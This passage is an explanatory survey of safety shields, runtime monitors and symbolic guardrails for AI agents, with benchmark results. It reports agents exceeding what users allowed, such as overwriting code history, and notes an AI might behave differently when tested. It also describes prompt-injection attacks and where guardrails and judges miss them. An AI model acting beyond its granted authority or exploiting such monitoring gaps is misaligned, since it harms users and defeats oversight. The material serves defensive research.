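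For a company that only processes refunds, the difference in degree may be enough, because the company can list the quantities that matter and check each of them. A general agent produces far more to read. Yang counts each token a language model generates (a word or piece of a word) as a separate pass, so with five checkpoints per pass, a reply of 1,000 tokens would produce 5,000 values. Nobody would read them all, so someone would have to decide in advance which ones to watch, as the company in Yang's example does with the refund amount. That is much harder for a general agent, because its builders can't foresee every quantity that will matter. The arguments for hybrids therefore support readability only at places that people choose beforehand, not across everything a general system does.

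In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center proposes explanations that don't need a human reader. It expects neural networks in general to contain structures too complex for people to understand fully, so it wants explanations written in a formal language. These explanations could be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. The center aims to invent an algorithm that would use them to estimate the average value of C(M(x)), where M is the network, x is an input and C is a function that scores the output. If C were 1 for an improper refund and 0 for any other outcome, the average would be the rate of improper refunds. This could help a company decide whether to deploy the network, but it wouldn't tell a customer why the network had refused a refund.

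## What can a module that blocks actions guarantee?

A safety module can stop an agent from issuing an improper refund, whereas an estimate of how often the agent issues them can only help a company decide whether to deploy it. The module requires information about what the proposed action would do, but not about how the agent reached its decision. The modules with the strongest guarantees are shields, which a program computes in advance from a formal model of the environment.

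### A car and a cliff

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to agents that learn by trial and error. It uses the example of a car heading towards a cliff to explain why a shield has to plan ahead. A rule against driving over the edge is useless if it takes effect only at the edge, when the car can no longer stop.

A small version with invented numbers shows the computation. The road consists of cells, and the car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step. At each step the agent can slow down by one, hold its speed or speed up by one, and then the car moves. These rules are the model of the environment. A state consists of the number of cells left before the edge and the current speed, and it is forbidden if the car has gone over the edge.

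The program works backwards from the forbidden states:

1. It marks every state in which all the actions lead over the edge. With 2 cells left and a speed of 4, for example, even slowing down moves the car 3 cells.
2. It marks every state in which all the actions lead over the edge or to a marked state.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing new to mark.

A car with 5 cells left and a speed of 4 is still on the road, but the program marks its state on the third pass because the car would need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop. In general, a car at speed v can stay safe if it has at least v(v − 1)/2 cells left. The shield permits only actions that lead to an unmarked state.

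| Cells left | Speed | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | Slow down, hold, speed up |
| 6 | 3 | Slow down, hold |
| 7 | 4 | Slow down |
| 5 | 4 | None (the shield never lets the car get here) |

The computation treats events in the environment that the agent doesn't control as an opponent's moves in a game. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. If a tailwind might push a moving car one extra cell per step, a car at speed 4 needs 9 cells to stop instead of 6.

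A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from or replace any unsafe action the agent chooses. It can also enforce rules about sequences of events. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. To enforce this rule, the program adds a timer to the state.

If the shield's model of the environment is right, the agent never reaches a forbidden state. This holds for a half-trained agent, and even for one that is trying to crash, because the proof depends only on the shield and the environment, not the network. The shield also never interferes with an agent that would have stayed safe anyway. It provides these guarantees without making the network any less opaque.

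The difficulty is the size of the model. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of states, and each added detail multiplies that number. A cyclist who could be in any of ten places makes the model ten times as large, and three such cyclists make it a thousand times as large. Builders therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, which takes judgment and skill. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that automates much of the other work, but the tool has to list the states individually, so it handles only small models.

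### When every action carries some risk

The shield described so far blocks any action that could lead to disaster, however unlikely that is. On a real road this would rule out nearly everything except staying parked. A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action like this:

risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × p_min(s′)

- s is the current state and a the proposed action.
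- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to the state s′.
- p_min(s′) is the probability of disaster from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a harmless state and a 10% chance of leading to an icy one from which even the best driver crashes 5% of the time. The action's risk is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so a shield with a 1% threshold permits it. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones.

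Pranger and Könighofer tested this on an agent that had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent fell in only a few times during training. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in.

A limit on each step does not limit the risk of the whole run to the same figure. The definition assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible after this step, but nothing forces it to be, and at the next step it can take another permitted risk. If every permitted step adds a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of disaster within n steps is:

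1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

The total is about 39% for 50 steps and over 99% for 500 steps. To keep the total for 50 steps below 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.02% per step.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) proved in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that this formula is an upper limit for shields that apply one threshold to every action. The proof requires that the agent start in a safe state, always know its true state, and never reach a state in which the shield permits no action. Earlier probabilistic shields usually compared each action with the safest one available. They lack even this guarantee, because the safest available action may be very dangerous.

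### The price of limiting total risk

A better shield would keep the total risk below a limit and, like the original kind, never interfere with an agent that already stays within that limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, May 2026) proves that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%, no shield can always do both.

The proof needs only five states. Suppose a drone flies to one of two valleys with equal probability. In each valley, it can take a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the overall probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A drone that takes the shortcut in either valley alone stays within the limit, but one that takes it in both always crashes.

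Suppose the drone is in the first valley and the agent chooses the shortcut. The shield can't determine what the agent would have done in the second valley, because the drone didn't go there. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it may be interfering with a safe agent. If it permits the shortcut, it has to block the one in the second valley, where it will interfere with a different safe agent.

Heck and colleagues work out three alternatives, each with a trade-off. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible everywhere else. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and keeps to the limit, but in tests it permitted no more than the original kind of shield. A saturated shield chooses where to permit risk, for example by permitting the shortcut in the first valley only.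 It keeps to the limit, and permitting any further behaviour would break that limit.

Heck and colleagues build towards a saturated shield from a log of the agent's past choices. They add one choice at a time and keep it only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The table compares this shield with two older kinds, using agents that ignored safety. The percentages show the share of the agent's chosen actions that each shield permitted, and the figures in brackets show the resulting total risk.

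| Task | Limit on total risk | No risk allowed | Limit on each action | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 20% | 2.0% (0%) | 73.5% (12.5%) | 96.8% (12.5%) |
| Power management | 5% | 77.1% (0%) | 100% (47.9%) | 84.8% (5.0%) |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 20.7% (0%) | 100% (24.0%) | 65.6% (20.0%) |
| Larger drone delivery | 5% | 16.0% (0%) | 16.0% (0%) | 25.6% (5.0%) |

In the power management task, the limit on each action blocked nothing, and the total risk was almost ten times the allowed level. The new shields always kept the risk within that level, but how much they restricted the agent varied widely. In the last row, the agent lost three quarters of its choices even though the shield used the full 5%.

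The new shields must also keep a record of the run so far, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the risks already taken. They can be updated with new choices between runs, but not during one. If the drone's shield were updated mid-flight, it could approve the shortcut in whichever valley the drone had reached. Each approval would look acceptable on its own, but the drone would always crash.

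The dilemma is avoidable if the agent commits in advance to how it will divide its risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget, which it must divide among the possible outcomes before it acts. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, may not exceed the current budget. The drone's agent could assign a budget of 100% to the first valley and 0% to the second, an average of 50%, and the shield would then permit the shortcut only in the first valley. Under mild conditions, this shield permits every safe way of acting and no unsafe one. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which applies to a shield that receives only the choices on the path actually taken.

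All these calculations need the right probabilities. Heck and colleagues assume that the builders know them exactly, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them from samples. In the latter's tests, a shield that used the single best estimate of each probability often missed its safety target unless there were plenty of samples. A shield that used a range for each probability and assumed the worst values within it met the target in tests on media streaming, a grid game and Pac-Man. But with little data, the agent earned less reward, and in some cases the ranges were too wide to build a shield.

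### A shield that relies on a neural network's eyesight

The car's shield looks up the number of cells left and the speed. If a neural network estimates the distance from a camera picture, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the car has 5 cells left at speed 3, but the network estimates 12. The shield then lets the car speed up, after which the car can no longer stop in time. Every step of the shield's reasoning was correct, but the distance it used was wrong, as happens when a neurosymbolic predictor's extractor misses a pedestrian.

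Scarbro and colleagues deal with this by having the network report a set of possible states. A method called conformal prediction uses labelled pictures to calculate how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. If the set contained both 5 cells and 12 cells, the car would have to slow down.

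The method was tested in a simulation where a small wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft that had to follow the centreline of a taxiway. Requiring more certainty made the sets of states larger. The robot then left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often, because no action was safe in every state in the set.

The paper does not prove a safety guarantee for the complete system. Conformal prediction requires the pictures taken during use to be like the labelled ones, but the shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore what the camera records.

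Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by measuring how often the network gives each report in each true state. These rates don't depend on which states the aircraft visits most. Because the labelled data are limited, they estimate each rate as a range. The shield combines these ranges with the history of the run to calculate how likely each state is.

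Their worked example has two states. The probability b of being in state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a report that is 70% to 90% likely in state 1 (w₁) and 20% to 40% likely in state 2 (w₂). By Bayes' rule:

new probability of state 1 = b × w₁ / (b × w₁ + (1 − b) × w₂)

The lowest result is 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.54, and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield uses the lowest result, so it permits the action at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6.

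This shield does come with a proof that, if the true rates lie within the ranges, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least (β × γ)^H. Here β is the shield's threshold, and γ is the smallest probability that an action approved with perfect perception keeps the system safe for one more step. The guarantee weakens with every step, as in the 1% example. On the taxiing task, γ was 1, a run had 20 steps, and the strictest threshold tested was 0.95, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a whole run was only 0.95^20, or about 36%.

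In practice the shield did better than that, but not well enough to be used at an airport. The table shows its results on two tasks at the settings with the fewest failures, alongside those of a similar shield that used the single best estimate of each rate.

| Task | Rates used | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Best estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | Ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
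| Avoiding obstacles | Best estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Ranges | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shield with the earlier conformal shield, using perception data from the earlier study. At its safest setting, the conformal shield cut failures to 12.5% of runs but left the aircraft stuck in 85.5%. The new shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%.

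Accurate perception seems to have mattered more than the choice of shield. On a pole-balancing task, where each report nearly identified the true state, every shield that was practical to run finished 97% to 99% of runs safely. The shield that used ranges was practical for the taxiing and obstacle tasks, which had 16 and 50 states, but not for pole balancing, which had 82. A general-purpose agent could meet far more situations than that.

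Whether getting stuck is acceptable depends on what the system can do next. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait for a person to take over, but one in the air cannot.

### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Even a monitor with perfect observations and a perfect model cannot enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider concluded that a monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens". A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

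"Send no messages after reading a file" is a rule of this kind. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program before it sends a message. "Nobody waits forever for access" is not such a rule, because however long someone has waited, access might still come at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a maximum waiting time would turn this rule into a safety property.

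Rules about secrets fail for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written in other runs, which the monitor never sees. Suppose an airline's agent must not reveal whether a passenger is on a watch list. Opening a message with "Hi" reveals nothing if the agent greets everyone that way, but it reveals that the passenger is on the list if the agent writes "Hello" to everyone who isn't. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading the list", and one that stops everything enforces every safety property, but both also block harmless messages.

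Schneider also notes that such a monitor can't enforce some safety properties. A deadline is probably one example. If an airline must pay a refund within 14 days, the monitor can detect that time is running out, but stopping the agent won't pay the customer.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the question to a gate on an AI agent's tool calls. Ray assumes at first that the gate always gets correct answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. The gate can then enforce a rule without disturbing any run that obeys it, but only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can keep track of what the rule depends on. Such rules include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

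No such gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate lets a payment through, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the money will already be gone. If the gate blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have sent the confirmation. Letting the gate replace one call with another doesn't help. For the same reason, a gate can't enforce the airline's rule about handing certain customers to a human. A company can sometimes settle for a related safety property, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment.

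Ray then drops the assumption that the answers are correct. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers depends on something recognising personal data, usually another AI model, which makes mistakes. Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 short instructions, some harmless and some malicious. The calibration method could keep missed violations to a target of 5% only by making every judge block everything. With a target of 10%, a judge built on Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

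Ray also put a small judge in front of a working agent. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the judge blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the judge and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those 5 to how the judge affected what the agent did next. A judge's score on a fixed list of examples therefore doesn't reliably predict how safe the agent will be with the judge in place.

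If a module's rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules forbids anything. Ray proves that a program can always determine this for a restricted rule language whose counters only go up, which can still express spending caps and revoked access.

### Five assumptions behind every guarantee

A proof that a module works starts from assumptions that the proof itself cannot check. The car and the cliff illustrate all five:

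- The specification is correct. The car's shield forbids going over the edge and nothing else, so it would let the car hit a cyclist.
- The model of the world is adequate. If the real brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the car may be unable to stop from a state that the shield treats as safe.
- The observations are true, or at least wrong no more often than the guarantee allows for.
- The module checks every action that could cause the harm. A shield on the pedals is no use if the agent can disable the brakes through a maintenance tool.
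- The module stays intact. Nobody, including the agent, changes its code, its table of permitted actions or its threshold.

If any one of these is false, the guarantee no longer holds, and a capable system may be able to make some of them false. Some modules can meet them more easily than others. The airline's gate applies its rule to one kind of call and one flight record, so it needs no camera and hardly any model of the world. A check like this can work even if nobody could fully model the agent's surroundings, as long as someone can write the rule.

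## How well do symbolic guardrails hold AI agents to rules in tests?

Researchers have tested symbolic guardrails like the airline's gate on agents for shops, airlines, phone companies and hospitals. The guardrails work well for agents with a fixed job and a short list of tools, and less well as the job gets broader.

### How a guardrail handles a call

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, follow an online shop's agent as it handles an exchange. An attacker has planted an instruction in text that the agent reads, a trick known as prompt injection. The instruction is to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card, and the agent obeys without asking the customer. LeanGuard, a guardrail written in the formal language Lean, deals with the call in four steps:

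1. The software that runs the agent intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's systems.
2. The guardrail takes the facts it needs from the shop's database and its own log of earlier events. Text in a tool's output doesn't count as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has agreed changes nothing.
3. It checks the rules. The gift card isn't on the customer's account, and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.
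4. It denies the call and tells the agent which rules failed. The agent then asks the customer, and the guardrail allows a corrected call after the customer confirms.

The decision follows one formula:

allow(c) ⟺ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

- c is everything the decision may depend on: the proposed call, the trusted facts and the log.
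- A permit authorises a class of actions. Without one, the guardrail denies the call.
- A requirement must hold whenever it applies, such as "the customer owns this order".
- A prohibition blocks an action outright, such as erasing an audit log.
- An error means that a fact is missing or garbled. The guardrail then denies the call, so a gap in the data can't become a permission.

Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, to define what such rules mean. They prove that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy under that definition. Since no tool runs until LeanGuard has allowed the call, the agent cannot make a change the policy forbids, as long as the facts match the real state of the shop's systems and every call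 that matters passes through the guardrail.

The policy itself could still be wrong, because a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The proof also doesn't cover how a conversation becomes a record of consent. In the tests, a language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

The alternative is to have a second neural network judge the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge for Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that writes software and runs commands. The judge is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might sway the judge's decision, and the tools' output, where an attacker might plant instructions.

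In tests on real work by Anthropic's staff, the judge blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but it missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, asking Claude to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the code's history. LeanGuard's rules prevent this kind of mistake by tying each confirmation to one exact action. But someone has to write those rules in advance, whereas the judge can assess a command that nobody foresaw.

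### Which rules code can enforce

A guardrail needs rules precise enough to program, but few of the benchmarks used to test agent safety contain any. Of the 80 benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 gave the agent no safety or security rules. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", with no definition of "unsafe". Together these are 85% of the benchmarks.

Hong and colleagues tried to infer the missing rules from the answers that the benchmarks counted as correct, but those answers sometimes conflicted. In a sales benchmark, the agent was supposed to refuse one question about whether a potential customer was "qualified", because answering would breach privacy, but answer another that differed only in its opening words.

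Hong and colleagues therefore studied three benchmarks for agents with a fixed job. τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car, came with checkable rules. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, did not, so language models wrote a policy for it. After setting aside statements that weren't rules for the agent, they had 126 requirements and looked for a way to enforce each one in code, considering six kinds of guardrail.

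| Guardrail | Example for an airline's agent |
|---|---|
| Validating a call | Check that the customer owns the ticket before cancelling it |
| Fixing the format | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message |
| Asking for confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm |
| Fixing the reply | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
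| Tracking information | Keep other passengers' data away from the agent |

At least one of these methods could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The share was higher for the two policies that came with their benchmarks (42 of 51 in τ²-bench and 17 of 18 in CAR-bench) than for the one that language models wrote (34 of 57 in MedAgentBench). The simple methods in the first four rows were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements, and validating a single call was enough for about two thirds. Programmers have written such checks for decades, but the benchmarks' own tools often lacked them.

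The other 33 requirements fell into four groups. The first covered the agent's manner, such as the medical assistant staying neutral. The second barred the agent from making things up. The third set the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The fourth required common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and applying that rule requires judging what counts as asking.

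Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get nothing. Developers would have to decide whether an occasional improper payment is worse than turning away people with a fair claim.

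### What enforcement does to the agent's work

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with the rules in the prompt, with and without guardrails to enforce them. The table includes only violations of rules that code could enforce.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a violation, no guardrail | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Tasks completed, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
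| τ²-bench (airline) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

The agents committed no violations with guardrails. The result had to be zero because the same code blocked calls and defined violations. Some checks also relied on the agent's honesty. Hong and colleagues had the agent supply the customer's ID with the call to confirm that the ticket belonged to that customer. An agent could presumably have passed this check by copying the owner's ID from the booking.

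Surprisingly, agents completed at least as many tasks with guardrails as without. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, while those on τ²-bench could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think refusals help because the agent learns what was wrong and can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

When the medical agent wrote its own requests to the records system instead of using eight fixed tools, the share of runs with a violation rose from 23% to 39%.

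In a larger experiment, Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, on 278 τ²-bench tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Their policy had 45 rules for 43 tools. Without a guardrail, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, no forbidden calls took effect, though the guardrail had a small downside.

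This 2% rate is far below the rates Hong and colleagues found, partly because Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that changed something. They also couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented, so the true rate is probably higher.

Task success was 72.7% without a guardrail and fell to 68.9% when LeanGuard reported only that the agent's call had not run. When it also reported the reason, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the result without a guardrail. The explanations also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents were less likely to repeat a call that had just failed. This fits Hong and colleagues' account of why refusals can help, although the two-point gain in task success from adding reasons could be due to chance.

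Lean can also look for a permitted alternative and prove that the policy allows it. After the runs, Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call and found a fix for 88. Most of the fixes sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the fixes, so how much they would have helped is unknown.

### Protection that comes from withholding permission

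LeanGuard's results against attackers look much more impressive, but they had a major drawback. Sankar and colleagues used DTap, a platform that simulates the applications an agent works with and attacks the agent through them. Direct attacks give the agent malicious instructions, while indirect ones hide them in material it reads. Each cell shows the rate without LeanGuard, then with it.

| Applications | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
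|---|---|---|---|
| All seven areas | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| All except medical | 59.9% → 2.5% | 15.4% → 4.5% | 60.2% → 24.3% |
| Phone company only | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% | 75.1% → 75.3% |

The policy required explicit authority for everything an agent did, and in these tests the agents had authority only to read, so they could look up a flight but not book one. In 1,918 ordinary cases, an agent succeeded without LeanGuard but failed with it. In 810 of these, LeanGuard first blocked a change that the agent had no authority or approval to make. In another 992, all medical, it refused to let the agent register the patient, so little else could work.

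In the travel tests, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 64.3% to zero, but the task completion rate also fell from 66.6% to zero. An agent that can't book anything can't make a fraudulent booking, so this result is weak evidence of how safe a working travel agent would be. The phone company is a better test because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes, but the result there shows only that LeanGuard can protect an agent that mostly reads. An agent with authority to make changes would give attackers more to exploit, and the DTap tests didn't include one.

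Some attacks can succeed without the agent making a forbidden call. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the agent changed nothing in the applications, and the harm came from what it wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. For customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark judged only by the agent's reply, LeanGuard reduced the success rate from 41.0% to just 30.2%.

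LeanGuard also stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, text instructions that control a computer directly. A shell command can start any program, so it is harder to check than a bank transfer, which has an amount and a recipient.

### Rules that failed with new tools

Rules can also fail when the agent's tools change. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested Nous, a safety system that combines 46 fixed rules with a language-model judge and other checks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests to help with crimes such as fraud and hacking, Nous caught all 176 harmful cases and blocked none of the 176 harmless ones. They credit the fixed rules with this result.

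They then used AgentDojo, which tests whether planted text can turn an agent against its users. The fixed rules caught 1 of 27 attacks (3.7%), and adding the language-model judge raised the total to 4.

Zhang and Jiang derived the rules from patterns in AgentHarm, so the perfect score shows how well the rules fit the cases they came from. Many of the rules named tools for running commands and reading files. Those rules didn't apply to the tools AgentDojo's agents have, which send money, send email and update calendars.

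An ordinary language model with no special preparation caught 62.7% of the harmful cases on AgentHarm and 59.3% on AgentDojo. Zhang and Jiang conclude that a model's understanding of harm carries over to new tools when rules tied to tool names do not. The comparison favors the language model, though, because on AgentDojo it was given a description of the attacker's goal, while a guardrail would have only the resulting tool call. The model also raised false alarms on 16% of AgentHarm's harmless cases.

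In a small follow-up, the same model was given only the tool's name and the values in the call, and it caught 1 of 12 AgentDojo attacks. A payment to a plausible account looks the same whether the user or an attacker chose the account, so any check, neural or symbolic, needs the user's request as input.

### The case for using both

*LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* argues that some rules need both kinds of component, such as the rule against helping anyone produce weapons. Suppose a user collects the necessary information over five conversations, each of which looks harmless. The model could detect that the combination is dangerous, but it has access only to the current conversation. The memory system stores all five but can't assess the danger of combining them. The user can therefore get the information even when both components work as designed. The paper proposes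 training models to consult records of past conversations, and designing those records to show what a model needs to judge the danger.

For simpler rules, developers can choose between the two. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends enforcing rules in code wherever they are precise enough, and using probabilistic methods for fuzzy aims such as avoiding flattery. It calls relying on the prompt alone "Pretty Please" enforcement, which can guide a model but not bind it. Under this approach, the airline would use code to enforce the ban on cancelling trips already flown, and a judge to decide whether a customer has asked for compensation.

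Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, are more sceptical of neural components. They argue that an agent does harm when it uses more authority than the user granted, and that training a model to refuse can't prevent this because the limits of that authority aren't in the text the model sees. They want checks outside the model that give each action only the permissions it needs. Results from Anthropic's judge suggest they are partly right. The judge caught most of the overeager actions by reading what users had written, so users' messages do contain some evidence of what they allow. But its mistakes were mostly about consent, as Li and Zhao would expect.

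Neural and symbolic parts can also share a single decision. *SCOPE* (2026) turns a written policy into a program in which small neural models answer narrow questions and explicit code combines the answers. For the compensation rule, a model might decide whether the customer had asked for money, and code would apply the rest of the rule. As in a neurosymbolic predictor, people can read only the symbolic step.

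The order of the checks also matters. If a call must pass both the rules and a judge, an attacker who fools the judge still can't get a forbidden action past the rules, but either check can block legitimate work. If a rule can approve a call by itself, the judge never sees that call. Claude Code lets users write such rules, and many users had approved every Python program, which in effect allows almost anything. Anthropic therefore ignores very broad approvals while the judge is on.

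### When nobody can list the tasks in advance

A fixed rule works for the airline because no one should be able to cancel a trip that has already been flown. For a personal assistant, the right rule depends on the request. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compare two requests to an assistant that can send money. The assistant should make a payment if the user asks it to refund someone who paid them last week, but a payment would be theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule must either allow both payments or block both.

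Their system, Sapien, has a language model write new rules for each request, which ordinary code then enforces. For the refund, the rules might require the agent to list last week's transactions first, then let it pay only a sender and an amount on that list. The model that writes the rules normally sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so text planted in an email can't influence it. But if the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list, Sapien lets the agent fetch the list and then writes further rules from it, so an attacker who can edit the list can change the rules.

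Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent and asked whether the rules left any way to achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they tested a simple list of permitted tools for each request.

| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (short tasks) | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks) | 23–35% | 63–85% |

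The ranges cover four models from Google and Anthropic. Agents completed only slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without rules, and in a sample of 80 Toolathlon runs, they completed 43 instead of 45. Writing the rules for a Toolathlon task took about two and a half minutes on average.

Nous was also tested on AgentDojo, where its fixed rules caught 1 attack in 27. The two studies measured success differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that Nous did poorly because its rules were written for other tools and tasks, and that symbolic rules can cope with unfamiliar tools if suitable rules are written in time.

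In Sapien, that something is a neural network, which brings back part of the original problem. The code enforces the rules exactly, but nobody has proved that they match what the user meant. This is why Hong and colleagues object to rules written for each task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Google and Nvidia, calls for formal verification of such rules, but describes checking that they capture the user's intention as an open problem. Vague requests make this worse. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have written, Sapien's rules allow a reply to either, even if one is an attacker.

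Sankar and colleagues also tested Progent, a guardrail that relied on a language model for its rules. Agents made forbidden calls that took effect in 36 of 1,390 runs with Progent and 28 without any guardrail, a difference that could be due to chance. The test used LeanGuard's own policy to define forbidden calls, which puts any other guardrail at a disadvantage, but the result is still a reason not to assume that model-written rules always help.

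More than four fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of some text. In one attack, the goal was to make a summary the user had requested describe a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire". A rule can check that the agent writes only to the right file, but judging whether the summary is accurate requires understanding its text. Sapien can ask a language model to make such judgments, though Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could always fool the model.

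They also removed a tool for running Python programs from the Toolathlon tests, because one call to it could do almost anything. LeanGuard similarly blocked shell commands that it couldn't interpret. For coding agents, which need tools like these for most of their work, a neural judge is the main check on commands that no simple rule covers.

That judge may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve or reject a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

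## Can proofs extend the guarantee to a general AI?

Where nobody has written a rule for what an agent does, the main check is often another neural network, which offers no guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose requiring a mathematical argument that the AI's effects on the world will be acceptable. Their design has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
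- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

A shield is a small example of a safety guarantee backed by proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to settings as complicated as a household or a power grid, with AI helping to build the models and find the proofs.

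They don't think testing can provide the same confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same. Other drivers may start cutting in more aggressively once they are used to such cars. An AI could also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

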